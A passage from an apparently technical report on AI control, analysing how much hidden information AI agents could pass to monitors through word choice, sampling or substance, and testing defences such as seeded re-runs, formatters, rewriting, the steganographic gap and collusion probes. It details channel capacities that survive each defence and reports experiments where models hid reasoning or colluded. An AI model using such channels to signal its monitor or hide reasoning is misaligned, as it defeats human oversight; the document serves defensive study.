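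The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly classes as dangerous. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The results section reports the rate only in graphs with axes in percent, so 0.01% is more likely, and the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. In a 500-token response, a 1% rate would produce about five false positives, while a 0.01% rate would produce about one in every 20 such responses (author's calculation). An auditor should measure the rate on the system in question before deciding how many mismatches justify an alarm.

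### What still gets through

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day. Stealing the weights would take about one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. By then, the provider may have discovered the intrusion, or the model may have become obsolete.

However, half a percent of a terabyte is 5 gigabytes, or 40 billion bits, which could still leave every day. A collusion signal of 6.6 bits would fit into that about six billion times (author's calculation). The check works against weight theft because weights are enormous, but a service that passes it can still fail the small message criterion by a wide margin. Even a thief may need only a short message. Rinberg and colleagues mention an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights and then needs only the key.

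The factor of 200 also depends on the starting point. According to an appendix to the paper, a token can convey at most about 16 bits, if the attacker can write any token they like. If the 0.5% refers to this maximum, about 0.08 bits per token remain. Natural text had only 0.62 to 1.56 bits per token in Pang and Bai's tests, so the capacity of an attacker who already had to write natural text would fall by a factor of roughly 8 to 20. At 0.08 bits per token, a collusion signal needs at least 83 tokens, and the partial products of the long multiplication need at least 825 (author's calculations).

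These limits assume an attacker with every advantage, including an accomplice who knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for servers that can't predict their random draws and have time to try only a few. This limit is roughly the share of positions where the check would accept more than one token, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens. If 2% of positions allow three tokens each, the limit is 0.03 bits per token, or about 16 bits in a 500-token response (author's calculation), which is still enough for a collusion signal.

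Checking a random sample also works better against theft than against a single signal. If 1% of responses contain hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one response in a million contains a signal, the same number of checks has less than a 1-in-2,000 chance of including it (author's calculation). To use re-running against collusion, an auditor would have to check every output that accompanies a consequential action before the monitor reads it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for outgoing traffic, in which the provider holds back any response that fails the check and regenerates it.

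All of this relies on several conditions:

- The log is complete, and nobody can change it afterwards.
- The attacker can't tamper with the checking server or predict which records it will select.
- No information leaves by other routes, such as the timing of responses.
- The seeds come from a trusted source.

The paper is inconsistent about the last condition. One passage allows the outside attacker to choose seeds, but the detailed list of assumptions rules this out. An auditor should follow the stricter version, because someone who can choose the seed can influence the output without causing a mismatch. For an agent, the log must also include every file and tool result the agent reads, since its next step depends on them.

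### What re-running can't show about the model

A successful re-run shows that the model produced the text, but it doesn't rule out that the model deliberately hid information in it. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, which excludes cases where a model reveals its own weights because they count as "intended behavior". The same exclusion applies to an agent that signals its monitor through its choice of words. The trusted copy has the same weights and receives the same prompt, so it chooses the same words and every token matches.

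At a temperature of zero, an agent's output is a fixed function of its weights and everything it has read. The output has zero entropy for somebody who knows all of these and can run the model. A monitor can still learn from the output if it hasn't read all the same material or hasn't drawn the same conclusions.

Temperature affects these two kinds of freedom in opposite directions. Suppose a model has reached a yes-or-no conclusion, with both answers equally likely. At a temperature of 1, it favors one of two wordings by 9 to 1 if the conclusion is "yes", and the other by the same odds if it is "no". The table shows how many bits of the wording depend on the random draw and how many on the conclusion (author's calculations).

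| Temperature | Bits that depend on the random draw | Bits that depend on the model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two figures always add up to one bit, which is the entropy of the wording for an observer who knows neither the draw nor the conclusion. Someone who tampers with the sampling can use only the bits in the middle column, and lowering the temperature reduces them. An agent that signals through its own choices uses the bits in the right column. Random sampling adds noise to this agent's signal, so lowering the temperature makes it clearer.

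Raising the temperature is not a dependable defence either. If the model gives its preferred wording a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1, the wording still conveys 0.80 bits about the conclusion at a temperature of 2 (author's calculation). The higher temperature would also cause more errors in the agent's ordinary work.

An auditor who has the weights can predict every token and still not know what the wording depends on. The agent might prefer one phrase because of the prompt's style or because it has decided to attack. Reproducible outputs make this easier to investigate, because if the auditor changes one detail of the prompt and the wording changes, random sampling can't be the reason.

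Hidden reasoning poses the same problem. If a model writes intermediate results into an innocent-looking answer, a re-run reproduces them too. The auditor can confirm that the text came from the model without learning that it also stores the model's reasoning.

Running one prompt many times at a temperature of zero gives an entropy of zero bits, or slightly more because of rounding. That figure is an upper limit only on the information somebody could add by interfering with the sampling, so varying the agent's inputs matters even more at low temperatures.

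### Which threats the two measures address

The table compares the effects of a low temperature and of re-running outputs with a trusted seed.

| Threat | Low temperature | Re-running with a trusted seed |
|---|---|---|
| Software that hides a message by controlling the random draw | Leaves less room, except at near-ties | Leaves very little room |
| Compromised server that sends out the model's weights | Leaves less room, except at near-ties | Slows the theft at least 200-fold in tests |
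| Provider that uses a different model or temperature | No protection | Detects many such changes |
| Agent that signals through its own choice of words | May make the signal clearer | No protection |
| Model that hides its own reasoning in its text | No dependable protection | No protection |
| Signals in the timing of messages | No protection | No protection |

Protection against software that controls the random draw is valuable because every method that came close to the entropy limit in Pang and Bai's comparison controlled the draw. With trusted seeds and a strict check of every output, an auditor can rule out most of the capacity measured in those tests. The check also reveals faults in the service.

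Lowering the temperature and checking that outputs can be reproduced do not change how many different outputs the task would accept. An agent that writes what its own network prefers passes these checks and can still choose among all of those outputs, so the auditor needs a different kind of limit against it.

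## Judging how much freedom the task leaves, and removing it

Task determinism is the degree to which a task fixes its output. The most direct way to judge it is to count the acceptable outputs. The sum 17 + 25 has one right answer, while an essay on the causes of the First World War has more acceptable versions than anyone could list. A program that sorts a list falls in between, because the task fixes what the program must do but lets the writer choose the names, the layout and the order of many steps.

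The count also depends on the form of the answer. An agent free to phrase its answer to the sum can write "42", "17 + 25 = 42" or "The answer is 42". If it uses all three equally often, the output has 1.6 bits of entropy. Allowing only the number reduces this to zero (author's calculation). The auditor can therefore often narrow an output without changing the task. A report form with one yes-or-no field and one field with five categories accepts ten outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, at most 10% of signals can get through such a form, provided the auditor has planted attacks with all ten possible entries (author's calculation).

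### Removing choices of style

Suppose a program leaves ten independent two-way choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the agent picks each option with equal probability. The program then has 1,024 equally likely forms and 10 bits of entropy. A formatter, a tool that rewrites code in a standard layout, fixes eight of the choices. That leaves four forms and 2 bits of entropy. By the miss-rate formula, the lowest possible miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 0% to 96%. The table shows the stages in between (author's calculations).

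| Choices the formatter fixes | Remaining forms | Entropy in bits | Lowest miss rate at *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 0% |
| 3 | 128 | 7 | 0% |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 36% |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 96% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 99% |

Fixing the first three choices does not stop a one-bit signal, and fixing the fourth stops more than a third of signals. A longer program might have 100 such choices. If the formatter fixed 80 of them, the remaining 20 bits would be too few to carry the 66 bits of partial products in the long multiplication, but enough for a collusion signal to get through every time (author's calculation).

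A formatter has an advantage over a low temperature because it works on the finished text. If two programs differ only in choices that the formatter standardizes, it makes them identical, so no reader can tell which one the agent wrote. This holds whatever key the agent and the monitor share, and whether the choice came from the agent's own preferences or from software that controlled the random draw.

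The protection works only if the monitor sees nothing but the formatted program and that program is the one that runs. Otherwise the monitor would be judging different code from what runs.

Ordinary code formatters mostly standardize layout and leave many other choices open. For example, eight lines that load software libraries can usually go in any of 40,320 orders, so their order can carry 15.3 bits, and sorting them alphabetically removes all of that capacity (author's calculation). A stricter tool could also rename variables by a fixed rule and delete comments, but unlike sorting, those changes would make the code harder for people and honest monitors to understand.

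No algorithm can reduce all equivalent programs to a single form, because it could then always decide whether two programs do the same thing, which computer scientists have proved impossible.

For a small, repetitive task, the auditor can instead list the acceptable forms and hold back anything else. If 1,000 ordinary outputs all fall into four forms after formatting, the auditor can be 95% confident that other forms make up less than about 0.3% of the agent's ordinary work (author's calculation). Blocking the other forms would rarely inconvenience anyone, and it would stop an agent from saving an unusual form for an attack.

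### How little freedom code has

Work on watermarks provides indirect evidence of how much freedom programming tasks leave. A common type of watermark makes a randomly chosen part of the vocabulary more likely at each step. That part usually contains a suitable word when the model is writing prose, but in code there may be only one token that works, and pushing the model toward another breaks the program. The number of broken programs indicates how little choice the model had.

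In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) ran this test with StarCoder, an open coding model, on three sets of Python problems. They compared a watermark on every token with one that skips low-entropy tokens. The table gives the share of programs that passed their tests. In both watermarked columns, the watermark was strong enough for the detector to rank a marked program above a human-written one at least 90% of the time.

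| Problem set | No watermark | Watermark on every token | Watermark on high-entropy tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Marking every token reduced the number of correct programs by a quarter on HumanEval and by two-thirds on DS-1000. Leaving the low-entropy tokens unmarked avoided much of this loss, which suggests that the freedom in a program is concentrated in a minority of its tokens.

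Lee and colleagues also tried a watermark designed to leave the model's output distribution unchanged. With a false-positive rate below 5%, the detector recognized only 4% to 9% of the marked programs, hardly better than guessing. Sampling with more entropy left more room for the mark, and the detector then recognized 33% to 43%, but the share of correct programs fell by about 40% to 50%.

Human-written solutions to these problems average 57 tokens. A program of that length needs at least 0.12 bits of entropy per token to carry a 6.6-bit collusion signal every time, and 1.16 bits per token to hold the 66 bits of partial products (author's calculations). The second figure is well above the entropy of ordinary text from two of the three models in Pang and Bai's tests. A short function is therefore an unpromising place to hide arithmetic, but an auditor can't rule out a signal there without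 measuring.

StarCoder is weak by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the basic observation has held up. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) describes next-token predictions in coding as nearly deterministic, and *SSG* (2026) describes them as sharply peaked at a few tokens.

But a watermark can be weak even when the text has room for a stronger one. *SSG* traces part of the weakness to the random division of the vocabulary. If only two tokens are plausible, a random division into halves puts both on the same side about half the time, and the watermark can't favor one over the other. With ten plausible tokens, all of them land on the same side only 0.2% of the time (author's calculation). A more balanced division improved detection without lowering the quality of the text. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) likewise argues that earlier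 methods were too rigid in excluding every low-entropy token. Both papers suggest that code has somewhat more room than the 2023 results implied.

Some of the freedom in writing code is in the comments. *Code Acrostic* (2025) found that deleting them greatly weakened two leading code watermarks, including the selective one from Lee and colleagues. Deleting comments doesn't change what a program does, so it is an easy first step for an auditor. But it isn't enough, because the paper's own new watermark remained detectable without them.

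### Rewriting prose

Prose has no standard form that a formatter could restore, so an auditor can instead have a trusted model reword the text without changing its meaning.

Removing freedom may matter as much for a task with one right answer as for an open-ended one if the agent explains its work, because the agent can still choose how to word the explanation. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured the entropy of answers from Llama-2-7B-chat. Answers to general instructions averaged 783 bits in 1,274 bytes, and answers to maths questions averaged 521 bits in 807 bytes. The maths answers therefore had slightly more entropy per byte, at 0.65 bits compared with 0.61 (author's calculation).

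Roger and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested rewriting. A program based on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-2-7B-chat answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the answer. A decoder then tried to recover the string, and a judge compared the quality of the answers before and after rewriting. The questions were 256 general instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 maths problems from the AQUA-RAT dataset.

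Roger and Greenblatt built the hiding programs themselves instead of waiting for a model to learn to hide information. They wanted methods at least as good as any a model would manage, so that the number of bits surviving the rewriting would be a cautious estimate. They tried six methods, some of which hid many bits per answer before rewriting. Afterward, almost all were below 2 bits per answer, and only those that harmed answer quality the most exceeded 1 bit. They express the result as at most 3 bits per kilobyte, which is less than half a percent of the entropy they measured in Llama's answers (author's calculation).

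The rewritten answers still have a lot of entropy because the rewriter makes random choices of its own. An auditor would learn nothing about the agent by measuring that entropy. The auditor needs to know how much of the new text depends on the agent's choices, so the experiment measured how much of the hidden string a decoder could recover.

#### What an average of two bits can conceal

Two bits per answer is an average, and how the researchers estimated it matters for short signals. They counted how often the decoder recovered the whole string and treated every other case as conveying nothing. Under that model, an average of 2 bits from a 30-bit string means that the complete string arrives in about 8% of answers (author's calculation). Another channel with the same average might deliver exactly 2 bits every time.

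These two channels are equally bad at carrying a long train of thought, but they differ for a collusion signal, because the first lets a recognizable message through about once in 12 attempts. Roger and Greenblatt found that other ways of estimating the average gave similar results, but an auditor worried about a single signal should report the miss rate directly.

#### The effect on quality

Rewriting reduced the quality of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8% on the general instructions. On the maths problems, the loss was very small compared with the quality gap between the two models. To check whether the rewriter was ignoring GPT-4's reasoning and solving the problem again, Roger and Greenblatt compared rewriting with having GPT-3.5 write new explanations from scratch, with and without GPT-4's final answer as a hint. Rewriting did better than both and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage.

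At October 2023 prices, the rewriter added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 and about 50% to users' waiting time. The ratios will differ for current models, but some delay is unavoidable because the rewriter has to read one text and write another.

The rewriter also has to be trustworthy. Roger and Greenblatt used a weaker model because it was less likely to notice a hidden message and preserve it. They point out that this approach will become harder if the best models become much more capable than the best model that can't hide messages. A much weaker rewriter would lose more of the value of the stronger model's answers.

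### Later tests of rewriting

A rewriter can also defeat hidden reasoning by making it readable. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tested this on a model that had learned to use code words in the coin-flip task. The researchers trained two rewriters, both based on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned only to produce text that led to the same answers as before. The other was also rewarded for reducing the steganographic gap, which measures how much more useful a text is to a model that can read any hidden content than to a trusted model that can't.

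Only the second rewriter nearly closed the gap. It left the reasoning as useful as before to the original model and made it much more useful to the trusted one. Nothing led the first rewriter to remove the code words, since they did not harm the answers. A general instruction to preserve the meaning may therefore be too weak, at least when the hidden content helps with the task. The evidence is narrow, though, because the demonstration used one small task with two possible answers and trained the rewriter against the same model whose text it had to clean up.

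*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, studied communication between two agents. It found that once a pair had established a signal with four possible values, rewriting the messages cut the receiver's accuracy from 98.8% to 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. But pairs who worked with the rewriter from the start still reached 75% to 87.5%. An auditor who tests a rewriter only on finished messages may therefore overrate it. The test should run for as long as the agents will work together, with the rewriter in place throughout.

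### What the limit means for each need

If Roger and Greenblatt's limit of 3 bits per kilobyte held for other tasks, it would clearly separate the two needs. The author's estimate below takes 615 bits per kilobyte, the entropy of the general answers, as the most that text could carry before rewriting.

| Hidden content | Text needed before rewriting | Text needed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion signal, 6.6 bits | 11 bytes | 2.2 kilobytes |
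| Partial products, 66 bits | 107 bytes | 22 kilobytes |

Twenty-two kilobytes is about 3,700 words, while the model's normal answers in these tests were only about one kilobyte long. A model that needed this much text to store four intermediate results would do better by writing them out openly. So rewriting could make hidden arithmetic impractical even if some hidden bits remained.

To have that effect, the rewriter must replace each part of the reasoning before the model continues from it, as Roger and Greenblatt propose for long chains of thought. Otherwise the model can read its own original words and use whatever it put there, regardless of what the monitor receives later. Blocking a collusion signal is simpler, because the rewriter only has to change the text before it reaches the monitor.

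Shorter pieces of hidden reasoning are harder to rule out. In another experiment, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to carry one hidden intermediate result with 18 possible values, which raised its success at the intended task from 54% to 80%. Encoding that result takes 4.2 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes of rewritten text (author's calculation), which is not much longer than one ordinary answer.

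The collusion signal needs 6.6 bits, so at just under 2 bits per answer it would fit into about four rewritten answers. If the monitor reads a whole session, the agent can spread the signal over several outputs before the attack. If the monitor's memory is cleared after each output, the whole signal must fit into one. But clearing the memory also removes the context the monitor would need to recognize an attack that unfolds over many harmless-looking steps, so it may weaken an honest monitor more than it hinders a dishonest one.

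All these figures come from tests of 2023 models on two sets of questions, using methods that the researchers called simple. They expected code and scientific papers to be harder to rewrite. An auditor could use the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte to plan a test, but would still need to run it.

### Choices that survive rewriting

The information in a text has two parts, the substance (what the text says) and the wording. Because the text determines its own substance, the two add up exactly:

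H(text) = H(substance) + H(wording | substance)

A perfect rewriter removes the second term but leaves the first, because it must preserve the meaning. Suppose a problem has eight correct solutions that the agent chooses equally often, and the wording of each carries 20 bits. Rewriting reduces the total from 23 bits to 3, and the lowest miss rate at *a* = 1% rises from 0% to 92%. Now suppose the agent writes a summary that includes any three of ten relevant facts. If all 120 possible choices are equally likely, they carry 6.9 bits, and the lowest miss rate stays at 0% even after perfect rewriting (author's calculations).

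Experimental results are consistent with the equation. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording destroys hidden content that depends on word choice, but content tied to the meaning can survive. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) found the same for the content of a model's reasoning, where only a rewriter that targeted the content itself closed much of the channel.

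Roger and Greenblatt distinguish two reasons why a rewriter may have to leave a choice alone. The first is that it can't produce an alternative, even though it understands the text. If an answer illustrates an abstract idea with an example, a weaker model may be unable to find another that fits. The second is that it doesn't understand the text well enough to tell which changes are safe. Two steps in a program might be interchangeable, but checking this can require thorough knowledge of the rest of the software, and a mistake would break the program.

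Since the rewriter can't make such choices itself, the auditor has to restrict them beforehand. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing an agent for using nonstandard examples, and adopting coding standards that leave fewer optional decisions. For the summary, the auditor could require all ten facts in a fixed order. That leaves no choice of facts, but it makes the summary longer and the important points harder to find. A rule that ranks the facts by importance would keep the summary short, but somebody has to write it, and the ranking will sometimes be wrong.

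### What narrowing costs

Moskowitz and Kang worked out an example in which security and usefulness decline together. A database keeps copies of its less secret records at more secret levels. When a user at the lowest level wants to change a record, the change goes through only if every holder of a copy accepts it. The user learns whether the change succeeded, so a malicious program at a secret level could leak information by accepting or refusing changes.

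The database can add noise to this leak by making users refuse at random. The receiver then can't tell a deliberate refusal from a random one, but honest changes also fail more often. If each user refuses with probability *p*, and there are *n* users besides the sender and receiver, an honest change takes 1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺² attempts on average.

Moskowitz and Kang plotted the case of *n* = 13. The author calculated the table's values for the same case from the formula for the wait and the standard capacity formula for this kind of channel.

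| Chance that each user refuses at random | Capacity in bits per attempt | Average attempts per honest change | Capacity × attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 28 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.0052 | 211 | 1.1 |

At 30%, random refusals make the capacity about 190 times lower, but honest changes take 211 times as many attempts. So the amount that could leak in the time one honest change normally takes, shown in the last column, barely changes.

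Some defences for AI agents have the same weakness. Replacing the agent with a trusted but less capable model on half of the requests removes half of the signals, but also half of the agent's advantage over the trusted model (author's example). The auditor gets a similar result by having the agent do half as much work.

A formatter avoids this trade-off because it removes only choices that have no value to the user, such as which kind of quotation mark a program uses. An auditor should therefore start by removing the choices that matter least to the user, and measure both the remaining bits and the quality of the work after each step. The author's rough ordering follows.

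| Restriction | Freedom it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard layout and alphabetical order | Style of code | Almost none |
| Deleting comments and standardizing names | Much of the remaining freedom in code | Code that is harder to review |
| Rewriting prose | Wording | Delay, some loss of quality and occasional errors of fact |
| Fixed forms with a few categories | Wording and most of the substance | Loss of detail that an honest monitor could use |
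| Prescribed methods, examples and facts | Substance | Worse solutions where the standard one doesn't fit |

Restricting the agent's choices prevents a short signal only if the auditor can remove enough of them. As the formatter example showed, going from 10 bits to 7 makes no difference to a signal at *a* = 1%. If fixing the last few choices would make the work useless, the earlier restrictions have had drawbacks without protecting against a signal, though they may still limit hidden reasoning.

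Some tasks can't be narrowed much. *Conceptual Steganography* found that removing a model's written reasoning hurt performance on hard problems too much to be a practical defence. In open-ended research, users want an agent because they don't know which solution it should choose, so a list of approved solutions would defeat the purpose. In this kind of work, the substance of the output alone can often carry more than 6.6 bits. The auditor then has to assume that the output has room for a signal and check whether an agent is sending one.

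## Testing whether the channel is being used

A channel can have room for a signal without carrying one, just as any long email could hide a message in its choice of words but almost none do. To use the room in an agent's output, the agent and the monitor need a shared convention for reading the agent's choices. They also need to be disposed to collude, so that the agent sends the signal and the monitor acts on it. Counting bits doesn't show whether either condition is met.

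An agent can lack the disposition to collude even when everything else is in place. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, which simulated committees of agents running the open model Qwen3-14B, some agents were invited to steer a vote together and told the decision was theirs. They usually also had a private channel for arranging it. Of the 2,362 invited agents, 560 (about 24%) refused.

Ordinary prose can be worded in enough different ways to carry a signal, so an auditor who assumed that every channel that could carry a signal was doing so would have to forbid most useful work. To allow that work, the auditor has to test how the agent and its monitor behave.

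### What the messages alone can reveal

The simplest test compares the agent's messages with innocent ones. Suppose a message is equally likely to be coded or innocent, and the auditor has to decide which. The highest possible share of right answers is

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between coded and innocent messages. If the two distributions differ by 10 percentage points, the auditor is right at most 55% of the time (author's calculation). If they are identical, the auditor can only guess, and neither more data nor a better test helps.

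The comparison also requires innocent messages. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that collecting innocent samples of a model's reasoning is circular, because the auditor would first have to know which texts hide something. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models that samples from one may not be a fair standard for another.

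### The square-root law

A sender whose imitation of innocent messages is slightly off can still escape notice by hiding little. Denamganaï gives a bound for this case. Let ε be the relative entropy between coded and innocent messages, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If a monitor sees one message of each kind, it can pick out the coded one with a probability of at most

1/2 + √(ε/2)

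Relative entropy adds up over independent outputs, and for a small change in an output's frequencies it is proportional to the square of the change. If the agent spreads *k* hidden bits over *n* outputs, the change per output is proportional to *k*/*n*, so the total is proportional to

n × (k/n)² = k²/n

To keep this total constant as the traffic grows, the agent can increase *k* only in proportion to √n (author's derivation). Steganography researchers call this the square-root law.

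Suppose hiding a bit in an output raises the chance that some feature the auditor can measure will appear from 50% to 60%. Each hidden bit then adds 0.1 to the feature's expected count. The table shows how many bits the agent can hide while keeping the auditor's accuracy to about 55% or less (author's calculations).

| Outputs | Hidden bits | Extra appearances of the feature | Usual chance variation | Hidden bits per output |
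|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0.001 |

With 100 times as much traffic, the agent can hide only 10 times as many bits, so the number of hidden bits per output falls toward zero as traffic grows. By this law, hiding the 66 bits of partial products in the long multiplication would take about 4,400 outputs, and hiding the weights of a one-terabyte model would take more than 10²⁵ (author's calculations).

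An agent can send a single bit in one output. The law limits how fast evidence can accumulate, and a sender who stops after one bit leaves almost none. Further innocent outputs make the bit harder to detect. In a log of 10,000 outputs, one hidden bit adds 0.1 to a count that normally varies by about 50. The auditor learns more by examining only the outputs that accompany consequential actions, because innocent traffic then no longer dilutes the evidence.

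The law applies only if the agent does not exactly match the frequencies of innocent outputs and the auditor knows those frequencies well enough to notice. If the match is exact, the hidden payload can grow in proportion to the traffic, up to the entropy of the outputs.

### The steganographic gap

A hidden message benefits its sender only if it changes what the receiver does, so an auditor can look for that effect instead of for traces in the text. The steganographic gap compares the text's effect on the receiver with its effect on a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the convention. One of the trained rewriters learned to reduce this gap.

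Both models do the same task twice, once with the message and once without. If R₁ and R₀ are the receiver's best scores with and without the message, and O₁ and O₀ are the outsider's, the gap is

G = (R₁ − R₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap with a maximum of 1:

G / (R₁ − R₀) = 1 − (O₁ − O₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose both models get 50% of the answers right without the message. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the outsider 60%. The gap is 30 percentage points, and the normalized gap is 0.75, so the outsider can't use three-quarters of what the message gives the receiver (author's example).

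The gap can be largest when tests on messages fail. If the task is to tell coded messages from innocent ones, and the receiver always succeeds, the normalized gap equals 1 − TV. The gap is therefore 1 for a code that leaves the message distribution unchanged.

#### Experiments with known codes

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tested the measure on hidden reasoning, so the sender and the receiver were the same model. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on maths, science and coin-flip problems. The researchers showed the outsider a copy in which a simple cipher replaced some of the words. When the outsider was also Qwen2.5-14B, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all of them were.

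In the second experiment, the researchers trained models to use code words in the coin-flip task. One model had two code words, and another had the same two plus two more. The table shows how well the measure distinguished them. The author calculated the outsider's gain in the first and third rows from the other figures.

| Receiver's code words | Outsider's code words | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Outsider's gain in accuracy | Normalized gap |
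|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 52 points | 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 50 points | 15 points | 0.70 |

The gap was close to zero when the receiver and the outsider were the same model. In each of the last two rows, the outsider lacks two of the receiver's code words, but the gaps differ widely. An auditor therefore can't work out the gap from the size of the code and has to measure how much the outsider can decode.

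The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on up to 6,000 samples of enciphered reasoning and tested how well other models could extract a secret from what it wrote. The gap grew with more training for every outsider they tried. It was smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family can partly read each other's ciphers.

An experiment with loan applications checked the test for false positives. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to summarize each application in a positive or negative tone that depended on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. The untrained version of the model, serving as the outsider, predicted the loan decision from the summaries as accurately as the trained one, with about 88% accuracy. The tone was a code in a sense, but anyone could read it, so the test correctly found no positive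 gap.

#### Choosing the outsider and the task

A weak outsider can create a gap where nothing is hidden. In an example from the paper, a message contains a noisy but open clue. A receiver that uses the clue is right 69% of the time, while an outsider that can't use it and always gives the same answer is right half the time. Conversely, an outsider that shares the receiver's convention hides a real gap. An auditor can guard against both errors by trying several outsiders and checking that each does about as well as the receiver on ordinary text.

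An outsider also does better with more time to think. When the researchers made an outsider reason for longer about the coin-flip texts, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank.

The result also depends on the task. In one experiment, the cipher changed words but left digits alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer maths and science questions correctly, but rose sharply when the task was to notice remarks that the model knew it was under evaluation, although the texts came from the same problems and went through the same cipher. The paper also proves that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message affects none of them, so adding tasks can reduce the number of undetected messages but not eliminate them.

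The auditor must be able to intercept a message, replay it to both models, and score their responses safely. The effect must also appear during the test, so the gap may be zero if the receiver needs information it will only get later. A receiver that recognizes the test can hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose.

The main difficulty in testing for a collusion signal is finding a suitable task. The auditor needs the right answers to score the two models. These are easy to get for maths problems, but if the message is "this is an attack", the right answer is whether the agent meant to attack, which the auditor doesn't know.

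### Putting an outsider in the partner's seat

Denamganaï looks at what the receiver does in its own work, so the test doesn't need right answers. If the wording of a message carries a code, rewording it should change the partner's action but not an outsider's. Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi) is the difference between the two changes.

The test used simulated markets in which three sellers and three buyers traded for ten hours. DeepSeek v4-flash played all six traders. In some markets, the wording of one seller's messages signaled to a second seller whether to keep its price or lower it. The first seller's messages were scripted so that their wording varied independently of their meaning.

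Afterward, Denamganaï drew 40 moments per condition from the logs and replayed each one to two listeners. The first was the partner, with all the information it had at the time. The second was a fresh copy of the same model, given the partner's role and the public history but not the partner's private instruction, memory or notes. Each listener responded five times to the original message and five times to a reworded one. Denamganaï sorted the responses into lowering, keeping, raising or withdrawing the price, and measured the total variation distance between the responses to the two versions. He used five more responses to the original to estimate how much a listener varies by chance, and subtracted that amount from the distance.

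For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read every seller's messages in each market and judged whether there was collusion.

| Condition | PoPLi | 95% interval | Markets flagged by the message reader, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 |
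| Shared reward and hidden code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 |
| Hidden code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 (for this row and the next) |
| Hidden code, stated intention disagrees | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | |

PoPLi distinguished markets with a code from those without one, while the message reader flagged markets that had only the hidden code less often than any other kind. When it read only the first seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. It raised false alarms because sellers without a script talked openly about minimum prices.

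PoPLi was near zero for the pair with a shared reward and no code, although the pair was colluding. The measure detects private codes, so it can't detect collusion between agents that don't use one. It also can't detect a code in the substance of a message, since rewording keeps the substance.

The evidence comes from one model and ten markets per condition. The sellers received their code from the researcher and had no reason to expect the test. Each replay changed only the latest message, so the test would miss a convention carried by earlier messages. The outsider had the same weights as the partner, so the test could also miss a convention contained in the weights. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another provider.

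PoPLi can also miss rare signals, because it averages over the replayed moments. If only one message in 1,000 carried a code, an effect of 0.59 would shrink to an average of 0.0006, which is too small to detect when even the narrowest interval in the table extends about 0.06 to either side (author's calculation). The full design takes 46 responses per replayed message, so the auditor can't compensate by replaying everything. The method is practical for a modest number of well-chosen messages.

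### Three errors in testing collusion monitors

An auditor can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model writes. A probe might detect a disposition to collude before any signal appears. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* examined what published probes respond to and called their seemingly almost perfect detection into question.

The study used 2,500 committee discussions, in which three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. In 1,000 discussions, some agents had a private instruction to steer the group toward the target without being noticed. In 300 others, agents received the same instruction with a note that they had decided to refuse. In others, agents coordinated privately for honest reasons or argued openly for the target.

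The first error is scoring a monitor after the vote. At that point, a rule that flags any discussion with a vote for the target ranks a successful collusion above an honest discussion 99% of the time. But the rule detects nothing before the vote, when a warning would still help.

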